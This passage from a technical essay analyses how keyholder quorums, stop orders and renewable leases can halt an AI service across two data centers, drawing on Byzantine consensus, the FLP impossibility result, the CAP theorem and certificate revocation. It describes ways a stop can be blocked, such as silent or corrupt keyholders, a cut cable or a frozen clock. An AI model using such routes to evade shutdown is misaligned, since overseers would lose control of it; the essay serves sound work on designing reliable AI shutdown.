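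The protocol distinguishes Byzantine replicas from "alive-but-corrupt" ones, which try to produce conflicting decisions but otherwise help the system to make progress. The reasoning is that an attacker can profit from spending money twice, while a stalled network earns nobody any fees. With q_r at 70 percent of the replicas and q_c at 80 percent, the protocol withstands 20 percent Byzantine replicas and another 30 percent that are alive but corrupt. I would not expect this to help a stop quorum much,

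 because a keyholder who profits while the AI system runs can block a stop simply by staying silent, and a competitor's accomplice can do the same to a restart.

Letting clients set different thresholds is also risky for stop orders. If East demands five signatures and West six, a stop order with exactly five halts East and leaves West running. Malkhi and colleagues accept that one client may treat a decision as final before another does. That suits payments, where a cautious merchant can wait for more votes, but two halves of one AI service should use the same thresholds.

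A client that trusts a known delay bound can get more protection by waiting. In the synchronous version of the protocol, it acts only after q_r replicas each report that, for twice the maximum delay, they saw no rival value and no change of leader. Honest replicas pass on what they vote for, so other honest replicas would have seen a rival vote by any of them in that time. On the private line that delivers every message within two seconds, the wait is four seconds. With a quorum of five out of seven, the rule is safe against four corrupt keyholders instead of two. But the client loses this protection if an attacker slows the line beyond the assumed bound.

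*Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) deals with that case by setting separate fault limits for safety and liveness, both when the delay bound holds and when it doesn't. One of its protocols tolerates faults in up to two thirds of the replicas for safety under synchrony, and in up to one third for the other three guarantees. The paper also establishes exactly which combinations of limits are possible. According to reading notes on the paper, the number of faults tolerated for safety under partial synchrony plus twice the number tolerated for liveness under synchrony must stay below n. As before, each silent replica the protocol tolerates counts twice, even on a fast network, if the protocol must also stay safe on a slow one.

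Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, start from the known limit for partial synchrony,

2t_L + t_S < n,

where t_L is the number of corrupt replicas tolerated for liveness and t_S the number tolerated for safety. The rows for q = 5, 6 and 7 all reach this limit, since each gives 2t_L + t_S = 6. Neu and colleagues proved that one protocol can offer every such pair at once, as long as t_S is at least t_L. With seven replicas that use quorums of five, a client demanding six votes is safe against three corrupt replicas in the 2019 protocol and against four in theirs. They gain the difference by adding a round of voting in which an honest replica locks onto a result permanently and never votes for anything that contradicts it. A stop quorum could borrow the lock only within a numbered period, because a permanent one would rule out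 any restart.

### The holdout problem

The case for easy stops and hard restarts rests partly on timing. A stop order may come at two in the morning and has to take effect before a deadline, while a restart can usually wait until people are awake. A designer can therefore allow for c₁ absentees when stopping and a smaller number, c₂, when restarting, which requires

n ≥ 3b + c₁ + c₂ + 1.

Nine keyholders are enough if two are corrupt, two are absent at night and none are absent by day. Five must agree to stop the system and seven to restart it. The larger quorum for restarting also suits anyone who fears that a running AI system could do irreversible harm, because they will prefer an unnecessary outage to an unjustified restart.

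The objection is that a hard restart can make a false stop last. Suppose the company requires three signatures to stop and all seven to restart, and a power cut shuts West down. If West needs a restart order before it may run again, any one keyholder can keep it off by refusing to sign. D could demand money for his signature. An honest keyholder who has lost a token causes the same outage until the company replaces it, much as one missing key ended the cryptographers' election. Hard restarts also make forging a stop more rewarding, since a thief with three keys can cause an outage that a single accomplice can prolong indefinitely.

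Removing the holdout, D, from the list of keyholders must require at least as many signatures as a restart, so D can block the removal too. If five signatures were enough, the same five keyholders could remove everyone who opposes a restart and then restart the service with the approval of all who remain. The real restart threshold would then be five, not seven, and a restart would be guaranteed to share only one signer with a three-signature stop. That signer may be corrupt. Mazières describes the same problem in closed consensus systems, which need agreement to remove a failed node and cannot reach agreement once they have stalled.

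Neu and colleagues are more optimistic about lost liveness than about safety violations, because people outside the protocol can restore liveness by removing faulty replicas, whereas a safety violation has already happened. For a stop quorum, the outsider might be a court or the owner of the data centers. But anyone who can replace keys at will can also override a justified stop, so this remedy lets the outsider order a restart alone.

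A keyholder who signs both a stop and a restart order in one period is easier to remove than one who refuses to sign, because the two signatures prove the offense. Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino suggest that operators could use such proof to exclude cheats after a conflict. Refusing to sign proves no offense, since it may be an honest judgment. The company can avoid giving any single keyholder a veto by keeping r below n, but this requires a larger s or more keyholders. It could also let a stop expire automatically, as some blockchain pauses do, but then the AI system may start again without anyone's approval.

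## What unbounded message delay makes impossible

The overlap rules keep a stop and a restart from both succeeding in the same period, but a split vote can leave the period without a valid order. Preventing this by having the keyholders' computers exchange messages and change votes would require a procedure that always settles on one order. This is an instance of consensus, where all honest parties must decide on the same one of several possible values. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic procedure can guarantee consensus on a network with no limit on message delays, even if the only possible fault is that one computer crashes.

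A stop order can still be reliable on such a network if it only has to spread from machine to machine, because that doesn't require consensus. It can't be guaranteed to meet a deadline, but this follows directly from the unbounded message delay, without the theorem.

### What the theorem states

Suppose each of the seven keyholders has a computer that starts with one input, "stop" or "restart". The computers send each other messages, and each can write down a decision once and never change it. A protocol is deterministic if a computer's next action depends only on its current state and the message it has just received. Fischer and colleagues ask three things of the protocol:

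1. No two computers ever decide differently.
2. Each outcome is possible from at least some inputs, which rules out a protocol that always answers "stop".
3. Some computer eventually decides, provided that at most one computer crashes and every message to a working computer eventually arrives.

The theorem is that no deterministic protocol for an asynchronous network meets all three requirements. Any protocol that meets the first two has at least one possible run, within the limits of the third, in which nobody ever decides.

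The other assumptions make the protocol's task easier. Messages arrive undamaged and exactly once, a computer can send to all the others in a single step, and no computer behaves maliciously. Only one computer even has to reach a decision. But the computers have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use time-outs, and they cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

### Why the decision can always slip

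The proof assumes that a protocol meets all three requirements and derives a contradiction. A state of the whole system, including messages in transit, is undecided if both outcomes are still possible and settled if only one is. A state can be settled before any computer has recorded its decision.

Some starting state must be undecided. If every starting state were settled, requirement 2 would give one settled on stop and another settled on restart. If the inputs of the first are changed into those of the second, one computer at a time, the outcome must flip at some step. The states before and after that step differ in only one input, say D's, but are settled on opposite outcomes. If D's computer crashes before it sends anything, the other six must still decide, and since they never learn D's input, they decide the same way in both cases. At least one of the two states was therefore undecided.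 With a majority vote, for example, the outcome is undecided when three computers start with "stop", three start with "restart" and the seventh is silent.

A protocol that starts undecided and always finishes must at some point become settled. This happens in a single step, when one computer receives one message and reacts to it. Fischer and colleagues show that an attacker who controls the timing can always avoid such a step. From any undecided state, with any message m on its way to computer G, the attacker can let some other steps happen first and then deliver m, leaving the system still undecided.

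Suppose this were false, so that m settled the outcome whenever it was delivered. Because both outcomes are still possible, m would settle it on restart at some moments and on stop at others. Two moments one step apart would then give different outcomes. Call that step s, and suppose m settles the outcome on restart if it arrives just before s and on stop if it arrives just after.

If s and m happen at different computers, they lead to the same state in either order. But if m happens first, the system is settled on restart and stays that way after s, while s followed by m leaves it settled on stop. The same state can't be settled on both, so s and m must happen at the same computer.

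If s also happens at G, suppose G pauses before either step. The other six cannot distinguish a pause from a crash, so they must eventually decide without G. If they decide on restart, G can then resume, take step s and receive m, which leads to a state settled on stop even though the six have already decided on restart. If they decide on stop, G can resume and receive m without taking s first, which leads to a state settled on restart even though the six have already decided on stop.

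The attacker can now keep the protocol undecided forever. The computers take turns, and each turn ends when one of them receives its oldest waiting message. The attacker arranges the earlier steps in each turn so that the system is still undecided when the turn ends. Every message arrives and no computer crashes, yet none of them ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough, because it prevents the other six from waiting for G.

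The theorem shows only that such a run exists, and the run may be very unlikely on a network that nobody is manipulating. Fischer and colleagues say the problem may still be solvable in practice. The timing of crashes also matters, because they give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the computers work at the start and none of those crashes later. With seven computers, each waits to hear from three others and then tells everyone whom it heard from. These reports let all of them identify the same group of at least four, whose inputs determine the outcome. The protocol can tolerate a keyholder who lost her token last week, but it may stall if a keyholder's computer crashes partway through.

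### When a stop order needs consensus

The theorem applies if East and West must make a joint, final choice between stopping and continuing. The company might want this because half a service is worse than none. In that case, if one site halts, the other must halt too, and if one commits to continuing, the other must never halt on that order. A machine then cannot take back a decision to continue, just as it cannot take back a decision to stop.

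The theorem also applies if both sites must halt after the same action. Suppose East and West process the same numbered requests from hospitals, and their records will disagree if East stops after request 8,000 and West after request 8,003. The two machines must therefore agree on where in the sequence to stop. Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) note in *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* that putting the inputs of several parties into one common order is equivalent to consensus. C could try to avoid this problem by naming the last request in the stop order, such as "halt after request 9,000". This works only if the stop order reaches both sites before they get to request 9,000, which an asynchronous network cannot guarantee.

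Many stop orders need neither kind of agreement. In a one-way stop, each controlled machine acts on the first valid set of signatures it receives. It should forward the set to the other machines before halting the AI system, so that a crash between the two steps doesn't keep the order from reaching them. The software that checks and forwards orders has to keep running after the AI system has stopped.

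The proof doesn't apply to a one-way stop because "continue" is never a final decision. A machine that is still running has not halted yet, so West and East don't disagree when West has halted and East has not. If nobody ever issues an order, no machine decides anything, which is correct. Requirements 2 and 3 of the theorem therefore don't apply. As long as one working machine receives the order and every message between working machines eventually arrives, all working machines eventually halt.

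Reliable broadcast, for which Gabriel Bracha designed a well-known protocol in the 1980s, is easier than consensus for a similar reason. If one honest party accepts a message, all honest parties must eventually accept the same message, but if the sender cheats, no honest party has to accept anything. A one-way stop is easier still, because two different valid stop orders have the same effect. Bracha's protocol has to prevent a cheating sender from getting different parties to accept different messages, but it doesn't matter if East acts on one stop order and West on another. The signatures also let each machine check an order without asking what the others received.

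Guerraoui and colleagues found that digital payments often don't need consensus either, although cryptocurrency designers had widely assumed they do. If each account has a single owner, that owner alone decides the order of its payments, and everyone else only checks that the account has enough money. Their system uses a form of reliable broadcast that works on an asynchronous network. In a preliminary test with up to 100 processes, it handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments per second as a consensus-based system.

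The result changes when several people can spend from one account. Guerraoui and colleagues proved that an account with k owners can be used to solve consensus among those k. Take three owners, numbered 1 to 3, and an account with 6 coins. Each owner announces a proposal and then tries to withdraw 6 coins minus their own number, which is 5, 4 or 3 coins. Any two of these withdrawals add up to at least 7, so only one can succeed. If owner 2 succeeds, 2 coins remain, and everyone can see from the balance that owner 2's proposal has won. Consensus cannot be guaranteed in an asynchronous network with a possible crash, so no protocol for such a network can provide a shared account that always works.

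Keyholders who can order both stops and restarts are like joint owners, because if one group's order succeeds, another's may have to fail. *Consensus on Demand* (2022) proposes a compromise for payments, running consensus only when two inputs conflict. Its wrapper protocol withstands complete asynchrony if n > 5f, where n is the number of participants and f is the number that are Byzantine, so seven participants could include one Byzantine participant. A stop quorum could instead make stops one-way and run consensus only for restarts. If the network then stalls the consensus protocol, the AI system stays off longer than necessary, which burdens the hospitals but doesn't block a stop.

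### Why no deadline can hold

A one-way stop eventually reaches every machine, but it may arrive too late. Suppose the company promises that East will halt within 60 seconds of C completing a valid order. On Monday night C completes an order at 02:10:00, and the network delays every copy to East until 02:12:00. On Tuesday night nobody orders anything. Up to 02:11:00, East's machine has received the same messages on both nights. If it halts by then on Monday, it also halts on Tuesday, which is a false stop. If it doesn't halt by then on Monday, the company has broken its promise.

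The same argument applies to any other deadline, because the delay can always be longer. It holds even with only one controlled machine, no crashes, no corrupt keyholders and nothing to agree on. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because East's chance of halting by 02:11:00 is the same on both nights. In practice the problem starts earlier, because the signatures have to reach C over the same network before there is an order to send.

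Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that if message delays have no bound, sending messages cannot ensure that all sites act within any fixed interval of each other. So West's halting puts no limit on how much longer East may run.

A company can still promise that East will halt within 60 seconds of receiving the order. Keeping that promise depends only on equipment in the building, but it doesn't help C while the order is delayed in transit. The only other option is to have East halt when messages stop arriving, as with a lease, and accept the false stop on Tuesday.

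### Ways around the theorem

Both problems disappear in a synchronous system, as long as its limits on message delay and on how slowly participants can run hold. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer's *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* extends the impossibility result to systems that lack only one of these limits. A fast private line is therefore not enough if an overloaded server can take arbitrarily long to process a message.

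Dwork and colleagues worked out how many faulty participants a deterministic consensus protocol can tolerate under each timing model. For seven computers, their results and the earlier ones they collect come to this:

| Type of fault | Known delay bound | Bound that holds only after an unknown time | No bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Any number | 3 | 0 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Any number | 2 | 0 |
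| Byzantine, without signatures | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With a known bound on message delay, the computers can work in rounds. In each round, every computer sends the others all the inputs it has learned. To tolerate up to f crashes, they run f + 1 rounds. A computer that crashes partway through a round may reach only some of the others, but at least one round has no crashes, and after it all the surviving computers have the same list of inputs. They can then reach the same decision by applying the same rule to the list, such as a majority vote. No deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in fewer rounds. On the private line with two-second delivery, tolerating two crashes takes three rounds, or about six seconds.

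A one-way stop has a similar worst case. If C's computer crashes after sending the order only to West, the order can take up to four seconds to reach East through West, which is f + 1 message delays for one crash. When nothing crashes, both machines halt within two seconds, whereas the consensus protocol just described always runs all its rounds. Either way, a 60-second deadline is realistic as long as the line delivers each message within two seconds.

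For partial synchrony, Dwork and colleagues designed a protocol that stays safe while the network misbehaves and finishes after it recovers. In the version for crashes, the computers take turns as leader, and each turn lasts four rounds:

1. Every computer tells the leader which values it can accept.
2. If at least N − t computers accept some value, where N is the number of computers and t the number that may crash, the leader asks everyone to lock it.
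3. Each computer that locks the value confirms this, and the leader decides once it has t + 1 confirmations.
4. The computers announce their locks, and anyone holding a lock releases it on learning of an equally recent or newer lock on a different value.

With N = 7 and t = 3, a value is decided only once four computers have locked it, and a rival value would need four computers to accept it. Since 4 + 4 is more than 7, the two groups would have to share a computer, just as stop and restart quorums share a keyholder. That computer can't accept the rival, because a computer with a lock accepts no other value. Network speed matters only for finishing, not for this argument. The protocol finishes at most 4(N + 1) rounds after the network recovers. For seven computers this is 32 rounds, or about 64 seconds at two seconds per round, so in the worst case the protocol misses a 60-second deadline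 even if the network recovers the moment the order goes out.

A one-way stop does better because it needs only one successful delivery to each machine after the network recovers. But the network in this model may lose messages before it recovers, so Dwork and colleagues have their computers repeat certain messages in every round. West's machine should likewise keep resending the order after it has halted its own AI system. The strongest possible guarantee is then that East will halt within a few seconds of the network's recovery. This can't be turned into a time limit counted from the order, because nobody knows when the network will recover.

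Randomization gets around the theorem by weakening the third requirement, so that the protocol finishes with probability 1 rather than in every run. Fischer and colleagues mention this possibility and cite early randomized protocols, including one by Michael Ben-Or. Computers that cannot settle the matter by voting choose their next votes by tossing coins, whose results an attacker cannot predict, and sooner or later enough of the coins agree. As a crude illustration, if all seven coins had to match, the chance would be 1 in 64 per round. The probability of still being undecided after 100 rounds would be about one in five, and it would keep shrinking toward zero without reaching it. Real protocols need less luck than that, but their running time is measured in rounds, and a round on an asynchronous network can last arbitrarily long.

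A failure detector tells each computer which others to suspect of having crashed, though it may make mistakes for a while. Consensus becomes possible if a majority of the computers keep working, every crashed computer eventually comes under permanent suspicion, and at least one working computer eventually stops being suspected by anyone. No detector can guarantee the last two conditions together on a fully asynchronous network, because that would contradict the theorem. In practice, detectors use time-outs, so they depend on the network eventually becoming regular. In a stop quorum, a detector could help the keyholders replace C when C's computer goes silent, but it cannot get the order to East any faster.

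### Acting together over a lossy link

Some stops require two parties to act at the same moment. Suppose East and West share a record that becomes corrupt if one site runs without the other, even briefly. C is at West and will shut it down by hand at the moment East halts, but the link between the sites sometimes loses messages. C sends East an order to halt at 03:00. If the order gets lost and C shuts West down anyway, the record becomes corrupt, so C waits for an acknowledgment. But if the acknowledgment gets lost, C will not act, so East's machine must not halt until it receives confirmation that the acknowledgment arrived. Each further confirmation leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

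Halpern and Moses discuss the coordinated attack problem, which they credit to Jim Gray (1978). In Gray's version, two generals on separate hills will win only if they attack simultaneously, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The only protocols that guarantee neither general attacks without the other are those under which neither ever attacks.

To prove this, suppose a protocol works, and take the run in which the two sides act after the fewest delivered messages. At least one message is delivered in that run, because neither side plans to act without hearing from the other. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so it acts either way. Since both sides always act together, the recipient must also act even if that message never arrives. The two sides would then act after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice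 of the run.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. For the two sides to act together, each must know that the other will act, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of this knowledge, so no number of messages is enough.

Letting the two sides act at different times doesn't help if the link may lose every message. Halpern and Moses also prove that no protocol can then guarantee that if one side acts, the other eventually will too, again unless neither side ever acts. This also limits the one-way stop, which can spread to every machine if messages arrive arbitrarily late. If every copy sent between West and East can be lost, West may halt while East never receives the order.

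Most stop orders don't require C to act jointly with the machine. East can halt as soon as it receives the order, without assurance that C will find out. C can learn of the halt from a signed confirmation, such as a certificate that an agent's authority has ended. If none arrives, C cannot tell whether the order or the confirmation got lost.

Two sites can halt together if they have a reliable link and synchronized clocks. If every message arrives within two seconds, C can send an order at 02:59:00 to halt at 03:00:00, and both sides can rely on it well before then. If their clocks differ by up to half a second, the halts can be half a second apart. Without a shared clock, even a small uncertainty about delivery time rules out exact simultaneity. In Halpern and Moses's example, a message takes either no time or ε seconds to arrive. Each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another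 ε seconds, and common knowledge would require infinitely many levels.

On a lossy link, C can settle for a high probability of acting together. If each copy of an order has an independent 90 percent chance of arriving, six copies all fail only once in a million attempts. The calculation no longer holds if someone cuts the cable, because all six copies fail together.

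## What a machine should do when it is cut off

Suppose someone cuts East's only cable instead of delaying messages to it. As before, the keyholders complete a stop order on Monday night and nobody orders anything on Tuesday night, but East's machine cannot tell the two nights apart. It must either keep running for as long as the cable is cut and miss Monday's stop, or halt at some point and so also halt without an order on Tuesday.

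This goes further than the argument against deadlines. A delayed order still arrives, so a machine that waits for it will eventually halt. But if nobody repairs the cable, the order never arrives, and only a machine that halts when messages stop arriving will stop. Changing k makes no difference, because the fault is in the connection between the keyholders and the machine.

*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) argues that most real networks lose messages only for a limited time, so a sender who keeps repeating a message eventually gets it through. The paper assumes that no malicious actor blocks messages indefinitely, which is reasonable for most databases. But a stop quorum also has to work against people who want the AI system to keep running and can cut the network cable.

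### The CAP theorem

The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000, rests on a similar pair of cases. The letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A service is consistent if it always answers correctly, as if it kept a single copy of its data, and available if every request eventually gets an answer. The theorem is that no service that stores and returns a value can guarantee both on a network that may lose messages.

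In Gilbert and Lynch's proof, a partition separates one server from all the others. A client has stored either v₁ or v₂ on the isolated server, and another client then asks a server on the other side for the current value. In either case, that server has received no message about the stored value, so it may return the wrong value if it answers, and it will never answer if it waits for such a message.

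East is in much the same position if we treat "stop" or "no stop" as the stored value. But a database server can withhold its answer, whereas East's machine has no neutral option, because the AI system keeps running while the machine waits.

The theorem's definition of availability also fits a stop order badly. As Kleppmann points out, the definition applies only to servers that have not failed, so a service could satisfy it by crashing all its servers. A data center that shut itself down would count as available even though the hospitals would get no answers. The definition also sets no deadline for answering.

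The theorem also doesn't settle which default is right. The database designers' preference for no answer over a wrong one can support either default. It favors halting if the answer is East's reply to a hospital, but running on if the answer is East's decision to halt. The case for either default has to be based on the harm that false stops and blocked stops would do.

Gilbert and Lynch also describe a compromise that limits how old information may be. A service might accept data that is an hour out of date but not a day, so it stays available through short partitions but not long ones. The equivalent for East is a limit on how long it may run without renewed permission.

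### How a lease works

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. They designed it for workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. A workstation with a ten-second lease can use its copy for ten seconds without checking with the server again. If someone wants to change the file, the server first needs the approval of every workstation that holds a lease on it. If a workstation is unreachable, the server waits until that lease expires, so a broken cable delays the change by at most ten seconds.

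A controlled machine can hold a lease to run the AI system. Suppose each lease lasts ten minutes, and the company requires q = 5 of the seven keyholders to sign each renewal.

1. East's machine notes the time on its own clock and sends the keyholders a renewal request containing a new random number.
2. Each keyholder who wants the service to continue signs a statement that East may run for ten minutes from the time of that request.
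3. When five valid signatures have arrived, the machine sets the expiry time to ten minutes after it sent the request.
4. The machine sends a new request every minute, so a new lease normally replaces the old one long before it expires.
5. If the latest lease expires, the machine halts the AI system.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing old signatures. Counting the lease from the time of the request means a slow network can only shorten it. If the signatures for a ten-minute lease take three minutes to arrive, seven minutes remain, and if they take eleven, the lease has already expired.

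Gray and Cheriton count from the moment the server grants the lease, so their formula subtracts only the time the reply takes and an allowance for clock error:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε).

Here t_s is the lease length the server grants, t_c is the length the workstation can use, m_prop is a message's travel time, m_proc is the processing time at each end, and ε is the allowance for clock error. A 600-second lease with two seconds of travel, half a second of processing at each end and one second of clock error leaves 596 usable seconds.

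To find the worst-case stopping time, suppose three keyholders stop signing at 02:10:00. Any five signatures must include at least one of theirs, which they gave before 02:10:00 in answer to a request that East had sent even earlier. Every lease East can still obtain therefore expires by 02:20:00, if its clock is accurate. If the clock may run slow by a fraction ρ, and halting the AI system takes δ seconds, a lease of length L guarantees a halt within

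T = L / (1 − ρ) + δ.

With L = 600 seconds, a clock that loses at most one second in 10,000, and five seconds to end the processes, T is about 605 seconds. Because T does not depend on message delay, a lease can guarantee a deadline even on a network with no limit on message delay, which no stop order can do. However, the deadline runs from the moment three keyholders stop signing, and they may need time to agree to stop.

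By 02:20:06 the keyholders can also conclude from the elapsed time that East has halted, even if the cable is cut and no confirmation can reach them.

The lease depends on accurate clocks. Gray and Cheriton identify two dangerous errors, a client clock that runs slow and a server clock that runs fast. Here, a slow clock at East prolongs the lease, and a fast clock at the keyholders' end makes them conclude too early that East has halted. The opposite errors are safe for file copies and only add some extra messages, but a fast clock at East can cause a false stop. If East's clock freezes, the lease never expires, so the AI system must not be able to alter the clock.

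### The trade-off with its sides exchanged

A lease also involves a trade-off between tolerating corrupt keyholders and tolerating silent ones. If five of seven must renew, five corrupt keyholders can keep the AI system running against everyone else's wishes. Three can halt it by refusing to renew, and anyone can halt it by cutting the cable for ten minutes. In general, if q of n keyholders must renew, q corrupt keyholders can block a stop and n − q + 1 silent ones can cause a false stop. The rule therefore tolerates q − 1 corrupt keyholders and n − q silent ones, which again add up to n − 1.

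Raising k makes stops harder to forge and easier to block, whereas raising q makes stops harder to block and false stops easier to cause. With b corrupt and c absent keyholders, a lease requires b + 1 ≤ q ≤ n − b − c, so the company still needs at least 2b + c + 1 keyholders.

Three keyholders can force a halt under either a lease with q = 5 or a stop order with k = 3. But a keyholder who cannot be reached counts toward halting under the lease and toward running under the stop order.

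On the night of the alarm, B had no token, E had no permission to sign, and a four-signature stop order failed. If the service had instead needed five signatures to renew its lease, A, C and G could have declined to sign. D and the thief could have supplied only two signatures, so the service would have halted within 605 seconds. But B and E could not sign an hour earlier either, when everyone else had reason to want the service running. Renewal would then have needed all five remaining signatures, so D could have shut down both data centers by not signing. With q = 3, A, C and G could have renewed the lease without D or F, and D and the thief still could not have kept the service running after the alarm.

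A partition between the sites can also halt both of them. Suppose again that A, B and C can reach only East and the other four can reach only West. With q = 5, neither site can renew its lease. With q = 4, West keeps running and East halts. Decentralized Thoughts, a blog on distributed computing, calls this majority partition availability, a property of Paxos and many modern systems.

Renewing every minute with five signatures takes 7,200 signatures a day for each data center. No company officer or regulator can sign at that rate, so the keyholders would use software that signs until its owner tells it to stop. Gray and Cheriton describe a similar shortcut for files that rarely change. The server regularly extends all clients' leases on these files. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for the lease to expire.

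With automatic signing, B's software keeps renewing while she sleeps, so her absence now helps keep the AI system running. A stop needs three owners who are awake and can reach their own software. Each owner's authorization of the software could expire at the end of each shift, but then three owners could cause a false stop by forgetting to renew it.

### The cost of a shorter lease

With a ten-minute lease, East takes at least nine minutes to halt even on a perfect network, because its latest lease is at most a minute old when three keyholders start refusing. A guaranteed halt within 60 seconds, with five seconds for ending the processes, requires a lease of no more than about 55 seconds.

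To illustrate the downside with invented figures, suppose East's link fails 247 times a year. Of these failures, 200 last 20 seconds, 40 last two minutes, six last 15 minutes and one lasts three hours. East requests a renewal whenever a tenth of its lease has passed, so, ignoring message delays, at least nine tenths of the lease remains when the link fails.

| Lease length | Worst-case time to halt | False stops per year | Signatures per day for East |
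|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,605 seconds | 1 | 1,200 |
| 10 minutes | 605 seconds | 7 | 7,200 |
| 1 minute | 65 seconds | 47 | 72,000 |
| 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 247 | 432,000 |

A shorter lease also makes sabotage easier. An attacker has to flood East's link for about ten minutes to outlast a ten-minute lease, but for only one minute to outlast a one-minute lease.

Gray and Cheriton recommended leases of about ten seconds for their file system. In their model, leases of that length cut the traffic for keeping copies up to date by 90 percent compared with having no leases, and kept the server's total load within 5 percent of what unlimited leases would give. But they assumed that failures were too rare to affect average response times, and a workstation whose lease expired on a working network only had to contact the server again. If every failed renewal shuts down a service that hospitals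 use, the best length is probably much longer.

The length of a lease can vary with the risk. Gilbert and Lynch mention an airline reservation system that requires fresher data as a plane fills up. The keyholders could likewise grant hour-long leases for routine work and one-minute leases after an alarm. But East would get the shorter lease only at its next renewal, so if someone has already cut the cable, East can keep running until its hour-long lease expires.

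### Web certificates

Web browsers have long faced a similar choice. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. If a thief copies the site's private key, the certificate authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, which amounts to a stop order. Browsers could check for revocation by querying the authority's server through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If no answer came, they could accept the certificate anyway (soft-fail) or reject it (hard-fail).

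In *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014), Adam Langley, a Chrome engineer, explains why every browser chose soft-fail. He notes that status servers are sometimes unreachable for innocent reasons. Hotel Wi-Fi, for instance, often requires a login on a secure page while blocking the server that could confirm the page's certificate. Hard-fail would also let attackers take down many websites by overwhelming one status server. Langley had warned in an earlier post (ImperialViolet, 2011) that an outage at a single authority could take down huge sections of the web.

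But soft-fail lets an attacker get around revocation easily. To use a stolen key, the attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, perhaps with a fake Wi-Fi access point. An attacker who can do that can usually also block the status query, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Even an attacker who cannot block the query can sometimes attach an old signed answer that predates the revocation and may remain valid for days.

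Some certificate authorities disagreed. In *Certificate lifetimes*, a 2017 CA/Browser Forum email thread, Kirk Hall argued that if browsers got an answer to 90 percent of their queries, warning users in those cases would greatly improve security. The reply quoted Langley's seat belt analogy. Hall's figure matters when queries fail by accident, but an attacker can make the one important query fail. Langley did consider soft-fail useful for checking signed programs, because someone who can email a malicious program often cannot block the recipient's status queries. By the same reasoning, a plain stop order may be enough when nobody who wants the AI system to keep running can interfere with the link.

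Browsers have also tried delivering revocations in advance. Chrome receives regular lists of important ones, so an attacker who wants to hide a revocation has to keep blocking these updates from the moment it happens. Firefox has received all revocations on desktop computers since version 137. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Chrome's lists include only about 1 percent of revocations, and Firefox updates its list every 12 hours. Sending regular updates resembles resending a stop order until it gets through. It makes blocking harder, but a browser that receives no updates still has an outdated list.

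### The move toward expiry

Langley suggested in 2014 that the lasting solution would probably be certificates valid for only a few days, or something equivalent. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, has since moved in that direction. Its *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made OCSP optional, with Google, Mozilla and Apple voting in favor. Under the ballot, authorities need not revoke short-lived certificates, which could last up to ten days at first and up to seven if issued on or after March 15, 2026.

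The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) shortens the maximum lifetime of ordinary certificates too. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted for it, and no certificate authority voted against it. The limit had been 398 days. According to a schedule published by the security researcher Helme, it fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days on March 15, 2027, and 47 days on March 15, 2029.

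The ballot's text describes status services as unreliable, but it describes validity periods and browsers' enforcement of them as "incredibly reliable". One reason it gives is that revocation, unlike expiry, requires several parties to act, and authorities sometimes miss the deadlines that the rules set for revoking certificates.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service for checking whether a certificate had been revoked on August 6, 2025. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026), published on January 15, 2026, announced certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin called revocation "an unreliable system" that leaves many users exposed to a stolen key until the certificate expires, up to 90 days later. A 160-hour certificate reduces that exposure to less than a week.

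Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown, since each query shows the authority which website someone at a given IP address is visiting. The change was therefore not only a judgment on soft-fail.

The shortest certificates are also still optional. McPherrin acknowledged that many website operators have not fully automated their renewals or would not be comfortable with such a short lifetime. The vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, the default, and it plans to reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028 (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated July 2026). Google's certificate authority postponed the end of its OCSP support to May 1, 2026, because some customers needed more time (Google, *October 2025*, 2025).

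In this system, a missed renewal causes a false stop. ISRG's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, from the organization that runs Let's Encrypt, suggests renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime and monitoring for missed renewals. With a 160-hour certificate, that leaves about 53 hours to fix a problem. Under the same rule, a ten-minute lease would leave East 200 seconds, which is too short to wake an engineer and have the problem fixed.

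Whether expiry works also depends on what the issuer checks before renewing. Langley pointed out that an attacker who controls a website can obtain new certificates from one authority after another, because the authorities check for control of the site, which the attacker has. A lease on an AI system has the same weakness if the keyholders' software renews it without checking what the system is doing.

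### Orders and leases together

A controlled machine can accept stop orders and also require a lease. Gray and Cheriton's original design combined the two approaches. The server asks workstations to give up their copies and waits for expiry only if one doesn't answer. They also describe the Andrew file system, in which the server notified workstations of changes and the workstations checked back every ten minutes in case a notification had failed. Operating licenses for AI chips and lease-based runtimes for AI agents use expiry in a similar way.

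The table compares the designs for seven keyholders, with k = 3 for stop orders, q = 5 for renewals and a ten-minute lease. It assumes that a working network delivers each message within two seconds and that halting takes another five.

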